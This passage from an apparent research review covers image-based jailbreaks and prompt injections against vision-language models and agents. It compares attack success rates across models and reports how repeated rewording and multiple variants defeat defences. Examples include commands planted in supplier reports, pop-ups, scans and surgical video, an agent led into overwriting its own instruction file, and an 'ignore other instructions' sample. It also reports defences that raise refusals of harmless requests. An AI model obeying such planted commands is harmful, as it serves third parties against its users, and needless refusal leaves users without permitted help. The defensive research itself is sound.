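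The harm from false alarms depends on what the service does after an alert. If it refuses every flagged diagram, it turns away nearly 20,000 harmless users to stop 90 attacks. It could instead send the flagged 2% to a slower, more careful check. If that check had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent, it would leave 81 true alerts and about 400 false ones, so roughly one in six would be true. Two filters that rely on the same extracted text would tend to make the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller. Checking the model's answers to flagged requests is more likely to add independent evidence, because the answers don't share the diagram's layout problems.

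In this example, a single filter would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.009%, or one in 11,000, for half of its alerts to be true. Tests with a few hundred harmless inputs can't establish a rate that low. If a filter raises no false alarms in n independent tests on harmless inputs, the usual 95% upper limit on its false-alarm rate is about 3/n. A developer would therefore need to test roughly 33,000 harmless diagrams without a false alarm.

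## Commands planted in documents by a third party

Suppose a head teacher gives a model a supplier's report on the school garden and asks how much compost the beds need. The supplier has added a line on page four telling AI models to end their answers by recommending its own brand. If the model follows this instruction, the head teacher gets an advertisement along with the quantity and may not realise why it is there.

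### The same command as text and as a page image

In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared how often models obey a planted command in a text document and in pictures of the same pages. They used 191 English sources with questions: 80 about research papers, 69 about documents from various fields and 42 that needed evidence from several passages. They kept the question and the command the same in both versions and told the model in a typed system prompt that the document was untrusted.

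The planted commands were of three kinds. The first told the model to answer and then add a marker on a new line, the second to put the marker and the answer together on one line in a set format, and the third to replace the answer with a fixed sentence. The table shows how often each model followed the commands, in per cent.

| Model | Add a line: text | Add a line: image | Reformat: text | Reformat: image | Replace: text | Replace: image |
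|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.8 | 5.0 | 71.7 | 11.4 | 98.7 | 78.0 |
| GPT-5-nano | 78.0 | 0.0 | 72.1 | 0.0 | 29.5 | 1.1 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 5.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94.0 | 47.3 | 97.9 | 59.8 | 30.6 | 0.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 65.1 | 4.5 | 61.6 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 64.9 | 0.6 | 89.3 | 6.7 | 3.6 | 0.0 |

In all 18 comparisons, the models obeyed commands in pictures less often than commands in text, but how often they still obeyed depended on the model and the command. Gemini followed about half of the picture commands to add a line or reformat the answer. Qwen ignored most of those but replaced its answer 78% of the time when told to, so a test that used only the "add a line" command would have made it look safe. Pictures could reduce Haiku 5.5's obedience only slightly because it rarely obeyed commands in text.

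Poor reading of the documents doesn't explain the drop. On the 46 sources where Qwen answered the ordinary question perfectly from both versions, it added the line 72.4% of the time with text and 3.4% with pictures.

The models answered the original questions almost as well from pictures as from text. Liu and colleagues scored answers by their word overlap with reference answers, and the models' picture scores were between 93% and 102% of their text scores. For each source, the researchers then wrote a new question that required combining two pieces of evidence. On these questions, Qwen's picture score was only 62% of its text score and GPT-5-nano's was 89%, while the other four models reached at least 97%.

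### Page design and repeated attempts

In further tests on 90 of the sources, Liu and colleagues found that enlarging the type from size 20 to size 32 raised the rate at which Qwen followed the replacement command by more than 25 percentage points. Widening the page image from 704 to 1,280 pixels had a similar effect. An application could use small, low-resolution page images for protection, but Qwen would then do worse on ordinary questions. Its score on them fell from 48.7 to 42.2 at the lowest resolution.

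Placement and wording also mattered. In the main test, the command was in the document's text. When the researchers put it on a separate page and made it refer to the user's question, Qwen added the requested line correctly in 51% to 59% of the picture documents, depending on the marker. Because this changed both placement and wording, they also tested wording separately. Replacement commands that repeated the user's question worked 18 to 30 percentage points more often than generic ones. A third party usually doesn't know the question, although someone writing a CV could make a reasonable guess.

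Printing a command twice raised Qwen's compliance with the reformatting command by 24 points in pictures, but hardly changed its compliance with the command to add a line.

A third party can also try several wordings, for example by planting a different one in each of several documents. Liu and colleagues prepared 16 versions of each command, ranked them on 30 sources and tried the best eight on the other 60. They counted a source as compromised if any version worked. With one version, Qwen added the line 37 percentage points less often from pictures than from text, but with eight the gap was only 3 points. With eight versions, the reformatting command succeeded on every source in both forms. Gemini's gap for these two commands also largely closed, but GPT-5-nano remained much harder to influence through pictures than through text. A low success rate for one fixed command is therefore little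 guide to how a model would fare against a persistent attacker.

### Reading a command without following it

When a planted command fails, the model may have misread it, or read it correctly and carried on with the user's task. Liu and colleagues separated these possibilities by giving three models the same pages with different requests. They asked each model to copy out the command, then to state what it demanded, including the exact marker or sentence. They compared the results with how often the model obeyed the command when answering the ordinary question.

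| Model and command, shown as an image | Copied correctly (%) | Identified correctly (%) | Obeyed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite: add a line | 91.1 | 91.1 | 37.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite: reformat | 97.8 | 93.3 | 57.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite: replace | 95.6 | 98.9 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5-nano: add a line | 51.8 | 64.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5-nano: reformat | 54.4 | 55.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5-nano: replace | 36.6 | 85.6 | 2.2 |
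| Qwen3-VL-8B: add a line | 66.9 | 6.7 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B: reformat | 72.0 | 24.4 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B: replace | 75.6 | 48.9 | 76.7 |

Gemini could copy and identify nearly all the replacement commands but obeyed none of them. GPT-5-nano read more than half of the commands to add a line but never added one. Illegible text therefore can't explain why the commands failed.

The low scores in the reading tests are harder to interpret, because a model can fail by obeying a command instead of copying it out. When Qwen received replacement commands as text and the user asked it to copy them out, it obeyed 89 of the 90.

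In another comparison, the researchers converted the page images back into typed text, left in any conversion errors, and gave the text to Qwen. Qwen obeyed 41.8% of the commands to add a line or reformat, compared with 71.0% for the original text and 1.1% for the images. If an application extracts text from uploaded pages and gives it to the model in place of the image, the model could therefore become much more likely to obey planted commands. Passing the extracted text only to a filter does not create this risk.

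### How a pictured command spreads inside the model

Liu and colleagues used Qwen's public weights to find the position where the model represents a command. They ran each document once with the command and once with a neutral description of it, then measured how the model's internal vectors differed at that position. Adding this difference to the neutral run could make the model add the line, reformat its answer or replace it, even though the document contained no command. Neither random changes of the same size nor the same change at a different position produced these responses. The effect was weaker for pictures than for text.

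Next, the researchers placed two codes in a document along with a command to use one of them. They then replaced the vectors at the command's position with vectors from a run in which the command named the other code. The model switched to the other code with text but almost never with pictures, even though a simple classifier could tell from the pictures' vectors at that position which code the command named.

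The researchers helped explain this by blocking the rest of the model from attending to the command's position. For text, the rate at which the model added the line fell from 90.6% to zero. For pictures, it fell only from 53.1% to 46.9%, and the researchers had to block the whole page to reach zero. Because the image encoder mixes information between blocks, visual tokens elsewhere on the page also carried the command. When the researchers kept the command's position blocked and replaced the other tokens with those from a page naming the other code, every response matched the one for that page.

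A defence that finds a suspicious sentence and hides only its visual tokens would therefore leave usable copies of it behind. Painting over the sentence before the image reaches the encoder should avoid this. The evidence comes from one small model, and other encoders may mix information differently.

### Drawing untrusted text as a defence

In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) proposed using the difference between text and pictures as a defence. Their method, Pictionary, is meant partly for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. An application turns each untrusted document or tool output into an image of black text on a white background before the model receives it. The user's request and the system prompt stay as text. The method removes nothing from the document and needs no change to the model.

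The study tested ten models. In one benchmark, a user asked for a summary of an article, CV, email or piece of code, and a planted command told the model to use an unrelated tool, such as one for sending email. At least one of seven fixed attacks succeeded in 75% of cases on GPT-5.4 mini when the document was text, and in none when it was a picture. On Grok 4.3, the rate fell only from 100% to 64.3%.

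Fixed attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is, so the researchers also ran two automated searches for attacks and paid seven specialists for 144 hours of attempts. They pooled the attacks and tried them on an agent doing banking tasks. The next table shows the share of cases in which at least one attack worked.

| Model | Tool output as text (%) | Tool output as image (%) |
|---|---|---|
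| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3 | 11.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0 | 16.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3 | 31.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77.8 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0 | 97.8 |

The defence helped most on some of the weaker models. It barely changed the results for the two strongest, which already resisted most of the attacks, and it failed almost completely on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. In Liu and colleagues' main test, that model also obeyed the most pictured commands to add a line or reformat. Haiku's 97.6% is partly due to the researchers' instruction to act without asking for clarification, which they added because the model often put off vaguely specified payments under the default prompt.

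Pictionary also outperformed three existing defences. In a small set of attacks on three models, it held the success rate to 3.6%, while the best of the three, which rewrites documents to remove commands, allowed 12.5% to 32.1%. The researchers didn't tune the attacks to each defence, so a determined attacker might narrow the difference.

Turning all tool outputs into pictures lowered success on customer-service tasks by about one or two percentage points. On programming tasks, where one wrong character can ruin an edit, Haiku 4.5 lost 9 points and GPT-5.4 mini lost 10, while Kimi lost none. Using the models also cost 26% to 55% more. Haiku correctly copied all words containing digits, web addresses or the @ sign from text, but only 92.7% of them from pictures. Many of the errors were in long strings of digits, so the method would be a poor choice for invoices with account numbers. It could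 also cause errors with tables, since models often read them better as code than as pictures.

Zhang, Baroian and colleagues attribute the protection to training, which teaches models to follow typed instructions but mainly to describe pictures. Before instruction training, Qwen3.5-9B obeyed 2.4% of planted text commands and none of the pictured ones. Afterwards, it obeyed 69.0% of the text commands and 4.8% of the pictured ones. Instruction training can't be the whole cause, because InternVL3.5-38B already obeyed 50.0% of text commands and 2.4% of pictured ones before it. Further training can also weaken the protection. When the researchers trained three models to follow harmless instructions in pictures, the success rate of pictured attacks rose by 13 to 19 points. Training models to operate computer screens might unintentionally have the same effect.

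The defence does not work on a scanned page, a screenshot or a slide saved as a picture, because the planted command is already in an image.

### Why pictures help jailbreaks but hinder planted commands

These results seem to contradict the jailbreak studies, in which pictures often made models more compliant. The following table compares some of the figures.

| Test | Task in the typed prompt | Success with text (%) | Success with picture (%) |
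|---|---|---|---|
| *FigStep*, average of six models | Answer what the picture asks | 44.8 | 82.5 |
| *FC-Attack*, Gemini 1.5 Flash | Respond to the flowchart | 36 | 76 |
| Liu and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, add a line | Answer a question about the document | 94.0 | 47.3 |
| Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, GPT-5.4 mini, fixed attacks | Summarise the document and answer questions | 75.0 | 0.0 |

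The numbers measure different things. Success means forbidden content in the first two rows and an action the user didn't request in the last two. One interpretation is that the results differ because of the user's authority. A jailbreaker tells the model in typed text to act on the picture, so the picture only has to keep the model from refusing. A third party's command comes with no such request, so it has to compete with the user's task, and models give commands in pictures less weight than typed ones.

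The best support comes from an experiment in which Liu and colleagues kept the page the same and changed only the user's typed instructions. The user either prohibited or permitted the operation described in the document, without restating it. Gemini rarely obeyed pictured commands when the operation was prohibited, but it obeyed every command in both text and pictures when the operation was permitted. With permission, Qwen also obeyed pictured commands to add a line or reformat much more often.

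Zhang, Baroian and colleagues found a similar pattern with harmless instructions, such as replying in French or in German. Six models followed nearly every instruction in a picture when there was no other instruction. When a typed instruction conflicted with the one in the picture, the models followed the typed one 2 to 300 times as often as the one in the picture. The mind-map jailbreak likewise needed a typed request to complete the map.

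Missing authority doesn't explain everything. GPT-5-nano obeyed far fewer pictured commands than typed ones even with the user's permission, and Qwen replaced most of its answers without any permission. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues give a slightly different account: refusing harmful content and following instructions are separate behaviours, and both are weaker for pictures. The two accounts are compatible, since weaker refusal would explain why a jailbreak succeeds once the user has asked for it, and missing authority would explain why a third party's command often fails. None of these studies used the same pictures for both cases, which would test this interpretation more directly.

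A user's request can also be broad enough to cover something a stranger has added. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) describes a harmless demonstration on his website. He gave Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, an algebra quiz with five printed questions and an optional challenge, and asked for a complete answer sheet. A second version looked identical but had a sixth question in the PDF's invisible text layer. Both assistants solved the sixth question and noted that it wasn't on the printed page. They didn't carry out other hidden instructions, such as one to produce a cryptographic signature.

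Howard ran each version once per assistant, so his four answer sheets can't establish a rate. They do suggest that the sixth question worked when the other instructions didn't because it looked like part of the work the user had requested. The hidden question was in the PDF's text but not in the page's visible image, so photographing the printed page would have removed it. Extracting the text and then drawing it, as Pictionary would, could have made the question visible.

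### Agents that work from screenshots

A planted command can do more damage when the model controls a computer. *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) contains 306 test cases built on imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, an email service and Messenger. A user gave the agent an ordinary task, such as finding cheap glasses. A pop-up, chat message or email contained the attacker's command, such as to alter files or send private information to a stranger. Nearly three quarters of the cases required access to the computer beyond the web browser.

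Cao and colleagues recorded separately whether an agent attempted the attacker's task and whether it finished. An agent that opens a private file but fails to send it has only attempted the task, but may still have done harm. Three language models judged each run by majority vote. On some platforms, the attacks deceived computer-using agents up to 51% of the time and browser-only agents up to 100%.

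The commands behind the 100% figure appeared both on the screen and in the page's underlying code, which some browser agents read directly, so the figure isn't a result about images alone. Agents were also more likely to adopt an attacker's task when it resembled the user's own, which fits the interpretation about authority.

Two later papers, both named *MIRAGE* (2026), restrict what the attacker can change. The one on web agents limits the attacker to a single bounded area of an otherwise unchanged page, such as a space that a legitimate visitor or advertiser might control. The one on phone apps puts commands in content that users post and tests five general-purpose models. It doesn't follow the agent after its first wrong action, so an attack counted as successful may not have led to harm.

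*Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the methods in *VPI-Bench* have become much less effective against the best commercial models. In its stricter test, the user made a realistic request, the attacker controlled only an image, and an attack succeeded only if the model took an exact harmful action or disclosed private information. Earlier attacks that wrote commands in the image succeeded at most 18% of the time on commercial models. The paper's own attack, which repeatedly reworded one line of text in response to failures, got harmful tool calls at least 47% of the time from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

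Models from 2026 can follow instructions in a third party's image even when the user's request has nothing to do with them. The attack is harder because the third party lacks the user's authority, but it can still succeed. In one demonstration, an image posted in a public chat channel led an agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro to overwrite one of its own instruction files, which left the agent open to later attacks.

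### Medical images

In medicine, a planted command can change a diagnosis. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, 2025) tested whether planted commands could make four models overlook cancer when describing images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers. The images included scans, skin photographs and tissue slides. The models missed 17% to 41% of the lesions without an attack and 57% to 92% with one. GPT-4o had the largest increase, from 22% to 89%.

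Those totals combine commands in the examined image with commands in the typed prompt or a preceding image, so they overstate what the study shows about images alone. Clusmann and colleagues also define the attack success rate as roughly the increase in missed lesions, whereas most other studies report the share of attempts that succeed.

Tiny or faint text, which people can easily overlook, worked about as well as large, clear text on GPT-4o and Reka Core. Faint text was much less effective on the two Claude models. On Claude 3 Opus, the miss rate fell from 69% with clear text to 14% with faint text, below its rate without an attack. Telling the models to answer ethically reduced the attack success rate only on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 64.8% to 27.8%. Developers have since replaced these models.

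Some of the same researchers later tested surgical video. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, gave four models 100 short clips, with tasks such as spotting a needle or a polyp. Misleading text shown throughout a clip reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 80% to 50% and Qwen 2.5-VL's from 70% to 16%. Text that appeared only briefly reduced accuracy less.

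In a closer look at bleeding, the text stated a false finding, such as that the model had detected no bleeding, and gave no order. Qwen's accuracy on ten clips without bleeding fell from 70% to 3% when the text falsely claimed that there was bleeding. A model trained to ignore every command in a picture could still make this mistake, because a false finding is not a command. The same would apply to a recipe table in which someone has changed 200 grams of sugar to 900.

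### Plain text and structured images

None of these experiments used the layout of a table or diagram to convey the planted command. Liu and colleagues and Zhang, Baroian and colleagues used pages of ordinary text. *VPI-Bench* used pop-ups and messages, *Repeat-After-Me* used a line of text on an image, and the medical studies put text on scans and video. Howard's hidden question wasn't in the picture. The results apply most directly to a table or chart with a complete command in one cell or caption.

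A command split across a diagram's labels is probably less useful to a third party than to a jailbreaker, who can type a request to complete the diagram. A supplier who puts an unfinished mind map in a report cannot control the user's prompt, and a request for a summary gives the model no reason to complete the map. The risk should be greater when the user asks the model to complete a form or answer every question on a worksheet, as Howard's quiz suggests.

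As a simple test, researchers could place the garden map in a report, ask a model either to fill in everything left blank or to summarise the report, and count how often the model writes a watering plan.

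## Instructions, training and limits that reduce the risk

If filters miss a harmful diagram or planted command, its effect depends on how the model responds and on what the application lets the model do. *OmniSafeBench-MM* (2025) divides jailbreak defences into those outside the model, which are easy to move between models but can add delay, and those built into the model. An application's developer can usually add a warning or an extra checking step, but retraining a model or altering its internal state requires access to its weights.

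| Defence | What it changes | Images in the tests below |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | The text the model receives | Flowcharts, unfinished diagrams, comics |
| Restatement or review | The steps before or after the answer | Comics |
| Safety training | The model's weights | Mostly photographs and other scenes |
| Steering | The model's internal vectors as it answers | Pictures with a block of text beside them |
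| Permissions | What the model's output can set in motion | None |

### Warnings in the prompt

AdaShield puts a warning in front of the user's typed prompt. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026) explains that the warning tells the model to check both the image and the request for harmful intent, refuse if it finds any, and otherwise answer normally. The static version uses one manually written warning. For the adaptive version, a second language model repeatedly rewrites that warning using a small set of malicious examples, producing a pool of warnings suited to different attacks. AdaShield then picks the warning that best matches each new input, and can omit the warning if the input doesn't resemble any known attack.

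*FC-Attack* tested both versions on its flowcharts and measured their effect on scores in MM-Vet, a set of harmless image tasks that test skills such as recognising objects, reading text and arithmetic. In the table, "success" is the percentage of harmful requests for which at least one of three flowcharts worked, and "score" is the MM-Vet result out of 100.

| Model | Success: no warning | Success: static | Success: adaptive | Score: no warning | Score: static | Score: adaptive |
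|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0 | 0 | 71.0 | 64.7 | 64.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 10 | 0 | 0 | 58.0 | 45.1 | 49.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 | 0 | 0 | 64.8 | 62.8 | 63.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 94 | 12 | 4 | 64.2 | 58.2 | 59.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 92 | 22 | 0 | 38.8 | 37.0 | 36.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 90 | 10 | 6 | 55.0 | 44.9 | 49.8 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 90 | 4 | 2 | 53.1 | 31.9 | 36.7 |

The static warning cut the average attack success rate from 58.6% to 6.9%, and the adaptive one cut it to 1.7%. The average MM-Vet score fell from 57.8 to 49.2 with the static warning and to 51.4 with the adaptive one. GPT-4o mini lost 13 points with the static warning, which stopped attacks on only five of the 50 requests.

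Scores fell much more for some skills than for others. With the static warning, InternVL2.5's score on questions that need outside knowledge fell from 42.6 to 16.4, while its mathematics score stayed about the same. *FC-Attack* treats the lower scores as a sign of excessive caution, but it doesn't separate refusals from poor answers.

A defence that intervenes only when an input looks risky may reduce ordinary performance less. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) proposes such a defence. On Qwen3-VL-2B, it reduced the success rate of *FigStep* pictures from 28.0% to 10.5%, while the model's score on ordinary tasks fell only from 59.2 to 58.9. Those pictures contain a complete forbidden request, which should make the risk easier to recognise than in a diagram of harmless-looking labels.

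### Why a split request may survive a warning

Li and colleagues tested a simpler warning against their own diagrams on GPT-4o. They instructed the model to check strictly for harmful content hidden in images and to refuse anything that might break its safety rules. With the warning, the attack succeeded on 33 of 70 requests (47.2%), down from 46 (65.7%).

The paper describes the attack as "almost unaffected", which understates the warning's effect. The drop in success is more than two standard errors, and the average harmfulness of the answers fell from 5.3 to 3.3 on a ten-point scale. But the same warning nearly eliminated the other attacks. Success fell from 28.6% to 2.9% for one that shuffles pieces of the image and text, and from 22.9% to 4.3% for one that blends images together. Li and colleagues didn't test the warning on harmless diagrams, so its effect on them is unknown.

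The difference may come from what the warning tells the model to look for. A flowchart from *FC-Attack* contains the whole forbidden request, so a model that checks the picture can find it. When a request is split across labels, each label may pass the check on its own, like "Walnut cake" and "Class 3" on the school menu. A warning might work better if it told the model to consider what the completed diagram would mean.

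This explanation is untested. AdaShield's warnings were worded differently from the one used on GPT-4o, and the two studies used different versions of the model. Running AdaShield on the split diagrams would show whether the disguise or the wording matters more.

### Harmless requests in the same layout

Ordinary image tasks can understate the drawbacks of a warning, because few of them look like attacks. Tan, Hu and Lee (2026) made a closer comparison in *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They put harmful and harmless requests into the same five comic layouts, which include an article, a speech and an instruction book. Each comic has three panels, with the request in the last one, and a typed prompt tells the model to complete the story. The 100 harmless requests touch on sensitive subjects. Although the comics aren't tables or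 mind maps, the model must also supply missing content.

Tan and colleagues counted a harmless request as refused if the model refused it in any of its comic versions. By this combined count, GPT-5 mini without a defence refused 25% of harmless requests, compared with 0% to 11% in individual layouts. Across 15 models, the combined refusal rate ranged from 0% to 25%. The success rate for harmful requests, counted in a similar way, ranged from 18.5% to 93%.

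They then tried the static version of AdaShield and a defence called Attack as Defense, which combines a warning with small changes to the image that are meant to trigger caution. Both greatly reduced the success of harmful comics on most models, by more than 80% on Qwen3-VL 235B. Both also raised refusals of harmless requests by more than 80 percentage points on several models, including Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.2 Vision 11B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B. Without a defence, those three refused 0%, 13% and 6% of harmless requests. With one, each refused at least 80% in at least one comic. Several small models replied "I am sorry" to a harmless comic asking how to introduce yourself.

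The researchers identified refusals by searching the first sentence of each response for set phrases. These include "cannot" and "Hello!", so the search could count a friendly answer as a refusal. Such errors should affect results both with and without a defence, so they are unlikely to explain an 80-point increase.

As with these harmless comics, a model that has learned to suspect the format may refuse the teacher's garden map along with harmful mind maps, because they look much alike. AdaShield's adaptive version could also have trouble telling them apart if it judges similarity mainly by appearance.

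### Putting the request into words

A model could also state in a full sentence what the user wants before deciding whether to help. For the garden map, the sentence would be "The user wants a watering plan for a school garden." For a harmful diagram, the sentence would be plainly harmful, and refusal training covers such sentences much better than sets of labels.

*DefenSee* (2025) extracts the words from the image, places them beside the typed prompt and asks a model to judge the two together. This puts "Please complete the diagram" and the gardening terms into one text, but the model must still work out how the terms relate. A full restatement would have to connect "Watering" to "School garden" and identify the blank. It could fail if the model followed the wrong line in the diagram or wrote something as vague as "The user wants help with a diagram."

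A correct restatement doesn't guarantee a refusal either. Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, gave models harmful questions about images and asked for either a written answer or a box around part of the picture. When the question relied on a social stereotype, the written reasoning of VisionReasoner-7B, which comes before its response, favored refusing to draw the box 64.5% of the time, but the model drew one in more than 99% of cases. An application would therefore do better to check the restatement in a separate step and pass the request on only if the restatement is acceptable.

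Tan and colleagues found some support for separate steps when they had models review their own answers. In early trials, small models could recognise a harmful answer but tended to repeat it when asked to judge and rewrite it in one step, so the researchers split the review into two steps. Compared with a one-step review, the two-step review reduced the success rate of harmful comics from 47.5% to 13.5% on Gemma 3 12B and from 84.5% to 68.0% on Qwen2.5-VL 7B, but the rate rose from 47.0% to 54.0% on Llama 3.2 Vision 11B. The next table compares the two-step review with no defence, using the combined counts.

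| Model | Harmful requests that succeeded: no defence (%) | With review (%) | Harmless requests refused: no defence (%) | With review (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 89.0 | 13.5 | 0 | 54 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 86.0 | 54.0 | 13 | 27 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 90.0 | 68.0 | 6 | 6 |

With self-review, Gemma went from refusing no harmless requests to refusing more than half of them, although the paper says self-review has little effect on such refusals. The model whose safety improved most also became the most likely to refuse harmless requests. Each review adds two rounds of generation, so the user waits longer.

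### Safety training with images

Training can teach a model to refuse without relying on a warning, but the model may not apply what it learned from one kind of task to another. Shayegani and colleagues found that five models refused an average of 62.9% of directly harmful questions when asked for a written answer, but only 19.4% when the same questions asked for a point or box on the image.

The researchers then trained Qwen3-VL-8B on different sets of examples. After training only on refusals of written questions, the model refused 1.8% of harmful requests to mark an image, down from 9.7% before training. Training only on refusals of marking requests raised that figure to 94.2% and refusals of harmful written questions from 78.0% to 95.6%.

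That second version also refused many harmless requests. On MOSSBench, a set of harmless requests with pictures that contain sensitive content, its refusal rate rose from 15.3% to 55.0%. Training on a mixture of both kinds of examples kept the rate to 24.7%, and the model still refused more than 90% of directly harmful requests in either form. If the same pattern holds for completion tasks, developers would need to train models on unfinished diagrams, including harmless ones.

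Some training sets cause much more over-refusal than others. Shayegani and colleagues cite a test in which training on VLGuard, an earlier set of safety examples, raised a Qwen model's refusal rate on MOSSBench from 21% to 95%. *When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026), which tests safety in everyday situations, also found that models trained on VLGuard often gave stock refusals.

*ContraSafe-VL* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a training set designed to teach models when an image should change their answer. Its 53,101 examples include 10,115 pairs with identical typed prompts but different images, one making the request safe and the other making it unsafe. The researchers edited images in both directions, from safe to unsafe and from unsafe to safe, so that signs of editing wouldn't reveal which image was unsafe.

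Part of the training minimises

L = −log σ(β [r(y; m, q) − r(y; m′, q)]).

Here q is the typed prompt, y is an answer that suits image m, and m′ is the paired image for which y is wrong. r measures how much training has raised the model's tendency to give y, β sets the strength of the preference, and σ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model's tendency to give y becomes stronger with m than with m′. If the prompt is "Please complete the diagram", a watering plan would suit the garden map, and a refusal would suit a map containing a dangerous request.

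The next table shows how often a judge rated answers to unsafe requests as harmless, averaged over eight test sets, and the average score on three tests of general ability.

| Model | Harmless answers: before (%) | After (%) | General score: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 71.5 | 96.9 | 46.9 | 46.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 80.8 | 96.9 | 56.8 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 92.0 | 96.4 | 66.3 | 65.7 |

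General ability barely changed. Qwen2-VL refused 6.3% of harmless requests after training on the full set, compared with 8.9% after training on 20,000 examples, so more data didn't simply make it more cautious. On a set of jailbreaks, Qwen3-VL's share of harmless answers rose from 60.0% to 79.6%, but this was still well below its average.

The safety scores may be slightly inflated, because the judge, SingGuard-8B, was also one of three models that labelled the training examples. Wu and colleagues don't report a separate result for tables or diagrams. Still, paired images suit completion tasks well, because the typed prompt can stay the same while the picture determines whether the model should answer.

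### Steering the model towards the user's request

Planted commands need a different kind of training or control, because many of them are meant to produce something harmless in itself, such as an advertisement. In *ARGUS*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tried to control which instruction a model follows. They trained simple classifiers on the model's internal vectors to detect whether it was following the user or a command in the image. The classifiers were almost 100% accurate in most layers of Qwen2-VL-7B.

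ARGUS first checks whether an input contains a planted command, and leaves the model alone if it finds none. If it does find one, it changes the vectors as the model writes each token of its answer. Suppose a classifier gives the vector a the score s = w·a + b, where a positive score means that the model is following the planted command. After the first token, ARGUS replaces a with

a − αw, where α = max[0, (s + τ) / ‖w‖²].

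This lowers the score to −τ, a chosen margin on the user's side, unless it is already that low. The researchers also searched for directions of change that damage the answer less. A final check replaces the answer with a refusal if the model still seems to be following the planted command.

To compare ARGUS with other defences, Lu and colleagues attached a block of black text on a white background to the side of each picture. The text was an instruction to the model to ignore its other instructions and print random strings.

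| Defence | Planted command obeyed (%) | User's task correct, command present (%) | User's task correct, no command (%) | Added time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1 | 30.9 | 49.6 | 0 |
| General warning about planted commands | 10.7 | 38.2 | 42.7 | 6 |
| Order to ignore commands in the image | 31.5 | 24.5 | 49.4 | 2 |
| Training to prefer the user's request | 2.3 | 41.1 | 40.7 | 0 |
| Editing the command out of the picture | 0.0 | 48.5 | 49.3 | 12,885 |
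| ARGUS | 0.1 | 46.3 | 49.6 | 3 |

Telling the model to ignore commands in the image made it obey them more often, possibly by drawing attention to them. Training worked much better but lowered the model's score by almost nine points on pictures with no command. Editing the picture gave the best results but took nearly 13 seconds. ARGUS came close to those results with almost no delay, although 4.3% of commands still succeeded without its final check.

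Steering doesn't need to locate the command on the page, so it may avoid the problem that Liu, Xu and colleagues found when they blocked only a command's own position. But the test used one small model and one type of command, written out in full. Lu and colleagues also limited it to one request from the user and one from the attacker. Steering may also fail against a planted question like the one in Howard's quiz, which looked like part of the user's request, and ARGUS isn't designed to stop jailbreaks.

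### Limits on what an agent can do

A very low failure rate can still be too high for an agent that reads many documents. If each planted command had a 0.1% chance of success, and the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of 1,000 would succeed is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Limiting an agent's permissions reduces the damage when the model follows a hidden instruction. Suppose a head teacher asks an agent how much compost a supplier's report recommends. The agent only needs to read the file and report a quantity, so the application can withhold tools for sending email, changing files and opening web pages. A command in the report to send out the staff list would then fail even if the model tried to obey it.

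The application could also keep the report away from any model that has such tools. A model without tools would read the report and return only a number and a unit, which ordinary software would check before passing them to the agent. An answer such as "240 litres" cannot contain an advertisement or a command. This restriction protects the agent's actions, but the amount may still be unreliable because the supplier could have exaggerated it.

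Some tasks need both untrusted content and powerful tools. An agent that pays invoices has to read them, and a line planted in one could change the account number it pays. The application could limit payments to known suppliers and ask a person to approve anything unusual. The approval screen should show the actual recipient and amount, because the planted line could also influence the model's summary. Frequent approval requests slow the work down, and people who see dozens of routine ones may stop reading them.

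Limiting a model's permissions does little to protect against a jailbreaker who only wants harmful text, because a model that can only write can still produce it.

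## How far the reported success rates can be trusted

Four studies of harmful diagrams tested GPT-4o, and their success rates range from 8% to more than 90%.

| Test on GPT-4o | Version | Requests | Judge | Success means | Rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, hand-drawn flowcharts | Not stated | 70 | Trained classifier | The flowchart works | 92.8 |
| *FC-Attack*, vertical flowchart | August 2024 | 50 | GPT-4o | The flowchart works | 8 |
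| *FC-Attack*, three flowcharts | August 2024 | 50 | GPT-4o | Any of the three works | 30 |
| Li and colleagues, mind maps | November 2024 | 216 | Llama Guard 3 | The mind map works | 69.0 |
| Mind-map study | November 2024 | Two public sets | People | Three tries, combined in an unclear way | 90 or more |

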